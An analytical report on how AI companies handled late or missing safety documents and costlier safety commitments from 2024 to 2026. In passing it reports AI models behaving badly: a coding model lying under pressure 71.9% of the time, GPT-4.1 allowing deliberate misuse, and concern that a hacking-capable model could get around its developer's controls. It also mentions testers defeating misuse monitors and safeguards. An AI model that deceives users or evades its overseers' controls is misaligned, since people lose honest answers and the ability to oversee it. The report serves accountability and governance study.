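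Under-reporting would also distort a comparison of AI companies on some duties. Outsiders usually can't see a skipped internal test or an ignored warning, so a company that discloses many of these may look worse than one that discloses none. This is less of a problem for a missing model card, which anyone can notice on release day whether or not the company reports it.

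## Late and missing safety documents at AI companies

Anyone can see when an AI company releases a model without its safety report, and the company usually has to comment. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough public evidence to compare inattention with the other explanations. Two involve Anthropic, and the others involve Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Journalists and campaigners write about missing documents and rarely about ones published on time, so the cases don't show how often these companies lapse. They are more useful for working out what each company knew and when.

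### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023. Its requirements included tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a second version, reviewed how well it had followed the first, and listed four ways it had not met the full letter of the policy. The policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes the list and a log of later changes.

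Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that testers don't underestimate it. These techniques include letting the model reason step by step and counting the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer, meant to leave room for models to become more capable before they became dangerous. It also changed its tasks for testing how well a model works by itself without updating the policy to match, although one reading of the policy required that update.

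Some of these promises were easier to keep than others. The testers could probably have met the deadline by starting three days earlier, and step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts mostly take extra computing time. The safety buffer was harder. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. More attention on the day would not have helped, because the mistake was to promise something that nobody yet knew how to do.

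Anthropic said the delay had allowed its teams to refine their elicitation, which made the tests better. This is a small example of the competing-attention explanation, in which staff miss a deadline because they are doing more careful safety work. The explanation is plausible, and the delay was only three days in about ninety. But outsiders can't tell whether the teams chose to take the extra days or ran late and noticed the benefit afterwards. Anthropic had also left basic elicitation techniques out of some of its tests, which is a little awkward for this explanation, though these may not have been the same tests.

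The best evidence of inattention is Anthropic's statement that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance with the policy and had begun to track gaps in elicitation systematically. It had probably been losing track of some of its duties. But inattention can't fully explain the lapse, because an internal report had already disclosed the missing techniques. Someone knew about them by the time that report was written, even if nobody had thought of them when the tests began.

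Anthropic found these lapses itself, and outsiders could hardly have discovered a missing technique in an internal test. It deserves some credit for that, as Toffel and Short's factories did for reporting their own violations. Its decision to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality work, is harder to judge. Two good rounds of testing a year may well be better than four hurried ones. But a three-day delay does not by itself justify adding three months, and the change halved the number of scheduled tests while models were improving quickly. Anthropic also judged for itself that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk.

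### Google's experimental release

Google's promises about Gemini 2.5 Pro were more public, because it had made them to governments. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, a report on a new model should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote this passage in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks.

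These promises look easy to keep. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and the first card was only six pages by Fortune's count. If the tests were finished, a few people could probably have written those pages in a week or two. Explaining the part governments had played would have taken a sentence.

The table gives the main dates, which come from Fortune's reporting, TIME's coverage of the lawmakers' letter, and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter.

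| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, free for anyone to use, with no model card |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version with a short card |
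| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with details of specific tests |
| Late June | A longer technical report appears |
| 29 August | 60 British lawmakers publish their letter, and Google denies breaking its commitments |

Google might have forgotten the card on 25 March, but it can't have forgotten it for long. In the week of the release, the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement never mentioned safety, and asked Google DeepMind for comment. By 2 April a spokesperson had told Fortune that the card was on its way, but it took another two weeks to arrive. Something other than forgetting must explain those two weeks, and it may explain the first week too.

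According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product, said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card with the production launch. She said it used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. This would be a reasonable policy for a small trial, but a few days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and had posted that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The lawmakers argued in their letter, published by PauseAI (2025), that calling a publicly accessible model experimental does not release Google from its obligations, and it is hard to disagree when the trial is that large.

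Still, Google may sincerely have read its promises this way. The pledges do not define a release, and Google consistently held that documentation belongs to a later stage. It published the card with a preview rather than the final version, slightly sooner than Doshi had suggested, although criticism may have prompted it to publish sooner. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson called it "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had gone back on its commitments and said a fuller safety report would come once per family of models.

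Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two other possibilities in a thread on X. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have adopted a new policy of withholding the results until a model reached all users. The dates give some support to the first suggestion. Google did not publish details of specific tests until 34 days after the release, when it reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. If the tests were complete by 25 March, it is odd that Google took so long to write them up. If they weren't, the card was late because of a more serious lapse, since Google had promised to assess risks before deployment.

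Google's silence about outside testers is even harder to explain as inattention. In April, Fortune asked Google directly whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. The document of 28 April mentioned external testers but did not name them. Google told TIME only in August that they included the institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

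Reporters reminded Google of a duty it could have met in one sentence, and Google still left it undone for more than four months. The eventual answer was slightly embarrassing, and strategic neglect and motivated inattention both predict silence in such cases. Google's formal statement in August said that outside testers, including the institute, check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception, but it left out the date. The silence could also have more ordinary causes that don't involve forgetfulness. The outside testers may have wanted confidentiality, or a cautious press office may have declined to discuss any of them.

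### Google's conduct after the criticism

A careless company should improve once people complain, and in some ways Google did. In November 2025 it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which it said included more essential information than its earlier cards. It also published a separate document on severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A strategic company would have done the same if it had concluded that another missing report would bring more bad publicity, so the improvement does not show whether Google had been careless or strategic.

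A new dispute followed within three months, when Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems, on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the reporters asked again, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

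A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, which would mean that users had spent seven days with a frontier model Google had not announced. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) partly supports this inference by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this description does not prove that the two were the same model.

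The answer may not matter much, because the framework's wording covers any large gain in performance, whichever model produced it. The scores somewhat exaggerate the gain because they compare a mode for hard problems with an ordinary model, so part of the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than the update. But Google evidently thought the update significant enough to document its performance, since Google DeepMind (2026) published results for the new Deep Think on tests that included all nine theory problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad.

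Google's two replies are also hard to reconcile, because it is unclear why Google ran more evaluations if the old ones were sufficient. If it did run more, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, and it could then have published a summary with little effort. This looks like a disputed reading of the framework, possibly with some strategic neglect, rather than forgetting, since Google answered two rounds of questions about it. The wait for a new card was shorter this time, though, at one week compared with three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

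### OpenAI's decision not to report on GPT-4.1

OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many tests. The White House commitments cover only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so OpenAI had quite a good case based on the wording. Google could not make the same argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it advertised the model as better than rival models.

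When CyberScoop asked for clarification for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a 2023 post in which the company had used the same words about the frontier. The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's safety framework, which focuses on releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new danger threshold. OpenAI had revised that framework in the same month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought people could reasonably disagree about whether to test *fine-tuned* models, which a company makes by training an existing model further. He also said it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier one.

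CyberScoop notes that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models, so its practice had changed even if the White House pledge did not require a report. A report on GPT-4.1 might also have been useful. SplxAI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases in which a chatbot had to follow safety rules. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI first used instructions written for GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. Rewriting the instructions based on OpenAI's advice improved the results but took four or five hours. These were failures to control a business chatbot, not signs of catastrophic danger, but OpenAI's customers would probably have wanted to know about them.

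A safety report on GPT-4.1 would apparently have taken only modest effort. On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened a website with a selection of its safety results, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models the site covered. So within about a month of the model's release, OpenAI had at least some results it was willing to publish. Critics got part of what they had asked for, but not a separate report.

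Because OpenAI stated its decision, forgetting can't explain why the report stayed missing. The company could have written the report when someone asked about it and chose not to, even in the unlikely case that nobody had thought about it before then and the company found its reason afterwards. Either OpenAI honestly believed the promise did not apply, or it judged that a report was not worth the effort, and it could easily have thought both. Neither requires bad faith, since OpenAI told the public what it was doing.

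### The late report on Deep Research

Two months earlier, OpenAI had been late with the report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes long answers with citations. OpenAI offered the tool to Pro subscribers on 2 February and said that other plans would follow (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The report came out on 25 February. *Deep research System Card* (Willison, 2025) notes that OpenAI was extending the tool the same day to the Plus plan, which cost $20 a month, compared with $200 for Pro.

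Deep research ran on an early version of o3, one of the models OpenAI later used to show that GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier, so the company could not easily call the tool unimportant. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI had completed its safety tests and reviews before the first launch, then took time for further tests before widening access. Transformer also received some information about the safety testing when it asked. Most of the material for a report therefore existed in early February.

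The petition *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card* complained at the time that OpenAI had committed to publishing the system card only when Plus users got access. A petition is weak evidence of a company's plans, but the dates are consistent with it. If the petition is right, OpenAI had planned all along to publish the system card later.

Both late reports came out at the start of a release's next stage, Google's with the preview version and OpenAI's with access for Plus users. Forgotten documents should appear at more random times. If each report had been equally likely to appear on any of the 30 days after release, the chance that both would appear on the day the next stage began is about 1 in 900. That somewhat overstates the case against forgetting, because a new stage could also remind somebody of the missing report or bring a checklist that the first stage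 lacked. But Google had already said publicly that its report would follow at a later stage, and OpenAI apparently had too, so a plan to publish late explains the dates better than forgetting does.

The plans were not necessarily cynical. A company that first releases a model to a limited group may want to learn from their experience before it writes the report, and the report may be better as a result. This defence works better for OpenAI, whose first users were paying $200 a month, than for Google, whose model was open to anyone online from the start. But in both cases, people who use the model in its first three weeks face whatever risks it has without being able to read the report.

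### xAI's missed deadlines

xAI was late with something more basic, the safety framework itself. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month. It said that a revised version would follow within three months, which gave the company a deadline of its own in May. That date passed without a new version, and the finished framework appeared in August.

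People sometimes confuse these two deadlines. Model Republic describes the August version as six months past a "self-imposed" deadline, but six months is the delay from the Seoul deadline, which applied to every company that signed. xAI missed its own May deadline by about three months. Whether it met the Seoul deadline depends on whether the draft it had published by February counts as a framework. Model Republic says that draft consisted largely of placeholders.

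A framework takes more work than a model card, because a company has to decide which risks it will measure, what level of risk is too high and what it will do if that level is reached. By 2025 companies could borrow from examples such as Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google's from May 2024, and the writing itself need not have taken much effort. But any definite threshold in a framework might later force the company to hold back a product. A company that expected this could have had a reason to keep the placeholders for as long as possible.

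xAI does not seem to have explained the delay in public. The February draft shows that somebody there was aware of the Seoul deadline, so inattention is a poor explanation for how little the draft contained. A shortage of staff could explain it, and so could a wish to have something to show at the summit for as little effort as possible.

xAI's missed date in May fits inattention better than anything Google or OpenAI did, but it fits strategic neglect equally well. There was no summit that month to remind anyone, and xAI had already done the part that other people were waiting for. Those facts are also consistent with strategic neglect, because a company that publishes when governments are watching has less reason to publish when they aren't. Without a statement from xAI or access to its internal messages, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

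xAI's actions during the delay help a little more in distinguishing inattention from bad faith. In July 2025 it released a new model, Grok 4, and TIME reported at the end of August that the company had still published no safety report on it. The framework and the report were therefore missing at the same time, but they shouldn't count as two independent lapses, because one cause, such as having nobody in charge of safety documents, could explain both. Either way, xAI was apparently focused on the product. Then, a week after finishing the framework, it released a model that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty, which an oversight about dates can't explain.

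### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about whether there was a lapse at all. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports, which regularly assess the risks from all of the company's models. Section 3.1 added two duties that apply between these reports, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* quotes both in full.

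When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion, in the model's system card or elsewhere, of how the new model's capabilities and tendencies change the report's analysis. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic must publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that the model poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

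The policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos the same day, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April the company announced the model and published both the card and a separate risk assessment. It offered access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. But Anthropic said in the announcement that many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

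The discussion was several weeks late if giving the partners access was a "public deployment", a term the policy does not define. The post argues that Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment, because the system card cites this duty as its reason for discussing Mythos. The post sees no principled reason to count giving the model to 40 organisations in April but not giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies in March.

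A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't. The commenter thought it much more likely that the passage in the card was just one paragraph that hadn't been given much thought. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied it carelessly, or drafted it when it still planned a general release and then failed to change it.

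The card partly supports the commenter. Anthropic wrote in one place that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and in a footnote two pages later that the model "has not been released". It also changed the policy's phrase "publicly deploy" to "release" when it summarised the duty. People choosing their words to get around the rule would probably have used them more consistently. The inconsistency suggests inattention to the wording, but it does not show that anybody forgot to publish the discussion in March.

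Another commenter rejected this defence, saying that Anthropic has a habit of implying it will do something and then, when people point out that it hasn't, claiming that technically it never said so. The commenter argued that the company should stop making ambiguous promises if it doesn't want to be held to ones it didn't mean to make. It is fair to argue that Anthropic should bear the consequences of its vague wording, because it wrote the policy and could have defined the term. The complaint is less useful as evidence of motive, because the person making the technical argument did not work for Anthropic, and the alleged pattern could come from careless drafting or from deliberate vagueness.

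The 30-day duty has a bigger gap. The clock starts only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant extra risks, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February, the discussion would have been due by about 25 March. If it decided on 9 March or later, or never decided, publication on 7 April was on time. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author could not tell whether that counts as significant and considered this part of the case unclear. Under a rule like this, a company can be late without breaking the rule, whether by strategy or through inattention.

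Keeping the promise may also have carried a security risk. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos. Publishing a discussion in March would have revealed that the model existed, and perhaps how good it was at finding security flaws, before the partners had had much time to repair their software. If Anthropic waited for this reason, it delayed deliberately, but not out of indifference to safety. However, Anthropic does not appear to have given this or any other reason, or to have replied publicly to the charge.

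Anthropic's policy log contains some indirect evidence. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, reworded the test for internal models to refer to models covered by an earlier Risk Report instead of public models. According to the post, the new wording might have excluded Mythos, but it came too late to affect a deadline in March. The log also lists two clarifications prompted by readers, neither about this test, and some smaller edits "for style and clarity". On 26 May, seven weeks after the announcement, version 3.3 refined the company's approach to updates on individual models between Risk Reports, which is the duty in dispute. Anthropic's description of that change does not mention Mythos. The clearer rule should prevent a repeat of the dispute, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke the earlier version.

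Anthropic has also kept promises of this kind. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anyone who faults the company over the Mythos dispute should also credit it for this report.

Anthropic's release of Mythos is perhaps the best example of a company dealing with large safety questions while a small duty may have slipped. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. It was also applying a new policy for the first time. But staff were not working only on safety, because they were preparing a launch with dozens of outside organisations. Anthropic also admitted in the model's system card that it had found oversights late in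 its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. The argument for discounting small lapses assumes that close attention keeps such errors out of important work, but by Anthropic's own account they occurred here.

### An excuse that nobody used

None of the companies publicly blamed a missing document on forgetting. That is a little surprising if forgetting was common, since an oversight is less damaging to admit than a deliberate choice. Anthropic came closest when it said in 2024 that it needed to track compliance better. Google and OpenAI maintained that they had broken no promise. Their lawyers may have preferred that answer, because a company that says it forgot also concedes that it had a duty. But companies that knew about the duty and had decided what they thought it required would probably give the same answer.

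The table lists the features of each case that favour inattention and those that favour bad faith. Deep Think and Deep Research have their own rows because the evidence about them differs from that about Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

| Case | Favours inattention | Favours strategic neglect | Favours a disputed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Anthropic admitted that it needed to track compliance better | It lengthened the interval far more than a three-day delay required | Parts of the policy were ambiguous |
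| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | At most the first few days without a card | Google left a simple question about outside testers unanswered for months | The pledges did not define a release, and Google called this one experimental |
| Google's Deep Think, 2026 | Nothing clear | Google said it had run extra safety tests but pointed to the old evaluations | Google said the mode ran on a model it had already evaluated |
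| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 2025 | Nothing, since OpenAI stated its decision | OpenAI dropped a practice it had followed for earlier fine-tuned models | The White House pledge covered only models beyond the frontier |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, 2025 | Nothing clear | The report apparently waited for wider access, although the main tests were complete | OpenAI may have seen the Pro release as a limited first stage |
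| xAI's framework, 2025 | No outside event marked the May deadline | xAI produced a thin draft for the summit and was late once it was over | The draft may have met the Seoul deadline on paper |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | The system card used the word "release" inconsistently | Publishing earlier would have revealed an unannounced model | The policy did not define public deployment |

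## What the same AI companies did when commitments were costly

If small lapses come from inattention, late documents should be a poor guide to how a company acts when its commitments are costly. On the stronger version of the argument, companies with untidy paperwork should act better in those cases. Only a handful of decisions since 2025 test this. In most of them, senior people considered the matter before the company acted.

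### OpenAI's rule on models that can hack

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as "High" as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

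OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tight security around a model rated High for hacking, and for safeguards against misuse by outsiders. If OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, because a model that can hack might get around the company's controls.

OpenAI put substantial work into preventing misuse. It built a two-stage monitor for hacking requests, and testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat it. They found six methods that worked on all the test requests, but OpenAI did not consider this a reason to delay the release.

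The dispute is about misalignment. OpenAI admitted in the card that it checked internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards. But it said the framework did not require those safeguards for this model. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

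The framework gives each side some support. The requirement has no condition in the table that sets it out, and the phrase about autonomy is in the next column, which describes the risk. But another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary from the previous April, said a High rating for hacking was "probably" enough.

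The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, which California's SB 53 law had made binding in January. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the wording did not look ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that indirect tests and expert judgments, including those of its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Model Republic, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

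The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards to top management, so inattention can't explain the decision to go ahead. It could explain the wording, if OpenAI meant to include a condition and left it out of the table by mistake. Even then, the company could easily have corrected the sentence before the release.

OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the rule. When OpenAI could not rule out that the model had a dangerous level of hacking ability, it assumed that the model did. It also lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model did not have that ability, even though US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI had the safeguards that the first assumption required, but not those it would have needed if it had assumed long-range autonomy.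 That difference may have influenced its judgment, although OpenAI also said its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI was more cautious that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its tests had missed. In August it decided that another model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the level above High. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company described the cost and delays of its new security measures as "great", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power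 as the activity it monitored.

This is the best evidence that a company with a record of missing documents will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety. It is less clear whether OpenAI was keeping a promise. Its framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under tighter security. That may comply with the framework, since OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical and was already setting stricter standards. But OpenAI also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for the slowdown, so it might have slowed down even without a framework.

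### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule for itself leaves less room for argument because it contains a number. In the framework it finally published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy only systems with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

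xAI wrote in the card that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. This is a reasonable point about the risk, since a model that plays along when a user asks it to lie may do little harm while fixing a program. But the framework made no exception for coding models. xAI had also run the test precisely because people could use the model for general chat, as it acknowledged in the same card. Model Republic adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act by themselves, as coding models do.

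xAI's staff clearly noticed the score. They did not mention the limit in the card, so it is just possible that whoever wrote it did not have the week-old rule in mind. If so, this would be the checklist argument in its purest form, with a company overlooking its own threshold. But forgetting does not explain what happened next. In December xAI (2025) published a new version of the framework with the same limit and still no exception, though adding one would have taken a sentence.

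Later scores are closer to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a rate of 47% for another xAI model when it reasons before answering, and 63% when it does not. That model is not mainly for coding, so xAI's defence would not cover the 63% rate. Model Republic reports 49% for a third model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI may have worked to bring its models under the limit, or it may have counted only the setting that passed.

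It is also unclear how much xAI would have given up to meet this threshold. The company would have had to delay a product or train the model further, which might have taken weeks or only days. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned models. If xAI's staff thought so too, they may have treated the threshold as a formality, and we can infer less from their conduct about what they would do with a model that could help someone build a weapon. Still, xAI chose both the test and the threshold, and a threshold that lets a model lie almost half the time is not strict.

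### Two cases of restraint at Anthropic

Anthropic's old policy set out levels of protection called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, mainly to make the model harder to steal and to stop people from using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

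The safeguards were a burden on much of the company. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that customers use, and other staff had to handle complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like its policy. If he is right, a written commitment led the company to accept this burden before anyone had proved that there was a danger.

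In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it had a model that needed ASL-3, the level below. Anthropic had since rewritten that policy, but critics still objected when Opus 4 came out without a full definition of ASL-4. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined". A precise definition might have committed Anthropic to safeguards that it could not build, so the promise may have been harder to keep than it sounds.

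The other complaint is that ASL-3 achieves little. A commenter on Karnofsky's post estimated that someone could get around the safeguards on basically any company's models with about ten hours of effort, so the safeguards would barely slow down a serious attacker. The UK AI Security Institute needed about that long to get around OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the commenter accepted that Anthropic's safeguards might still satisfy its commitment.

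The second case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, and Williams and Freund point out that the policy's latest version no longer mentioned hacking. Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, reached the public in June, so Anthropic presumably gave up about two months of wider sales.

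Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the best single case for the claim that small lapses go together with good conduct, because its risk discussion of the model may have been late. But Anthropic had not promised to withhold the model, so it did more than its rules required there and possibly less than they required with the risk discussion. The decision is encouraging evidence that Anthropic takes danger seriously, but it is less useful for predicting whether the company will follow a written rule its leaders disagree with.

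### The promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise six weeks before it announced Mythos. Under the old policy, the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It also changed protection against theft by governments from a commitment to an industry-wide recommendation. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

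The old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund describe a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had been pushing for it since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "enormous" pressure to find that the models were not capable enough or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company gave in to it.

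His account exposes a weakness in the earlier calculation, which assumed that noticing a crossed threshold depends only on attention. If finding that a model has crossed the threshold would force the company to stop work for years, the people who study the question most closely also have the strongest reason to find that it hasn't.

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused alone in that gap would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would gain. He also argues that strict rules can divert safety-minded staff from their most important work to compliance, and tempt people to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose. This insider's account gives some support to the competing-attention explanation of small lapses. Finally,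 he doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, and thinks it better to admit that early than to abandon the promise at the last moment. OpenAI did pause training that summer, but only for two weeks, which is too short to contradict his view.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

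The commenter who doubted the value of ASL-3 was harsher, calling the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. According to this commenter, Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The commenter had also warned that security against government hackers was unachievable, and had met with "broad dismissal". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

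If the commenter's account is right, Anthropic promised something without knowing how to deliver it, as it had done on a smaller scale with the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy. Overconfidence when writing its rules would then explain both the small lapse and the large retreat, and neither forgetfulness nor bad faith is needed to explain them.

### Scores for more companies

Two scorecards cover more companies, though in less depth. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so companies got no credit for actions they hadn't disclosed.

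Companies scored worst on an expensive commitment, protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average was also low, at 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half the companies scored zero, although a large company can afford to reward such reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed a demanding question about whether their testing covered every listed risk. Yet OpenAI failed two questions that called mainly for writing, on its model's limitations and its appropriate uses. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Commercial benefit seems to explain these differences at least as well as cost does.

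The figure for model weights may also make the companies look more careless than they are. Publishing details of a company's security can weaken it, and as Wang and colleagues point out, some of the companies that made the commitment largely don't develop models.

Companies that scored on weight security, which is expensive, also did better on everything else. Based on the published scores, the five companies with any credit for weight security passed an average of 79% of the other 27 questions, compared with 46% for the remaining eleven. The reverse would be expected if companies with good conduct on expensive matters let small ones slip. However, the five are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have a lot of staff and publish a lot, so their size may explain both their credit for weight security and their higher pass rate. The other 27 questions also include some expensive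 matters.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index supports the same conclusion. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares the companies' grades for information sharing, which mostly takes little effort, with their grades for existential safety, which covers plans, monitoring and research to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe.

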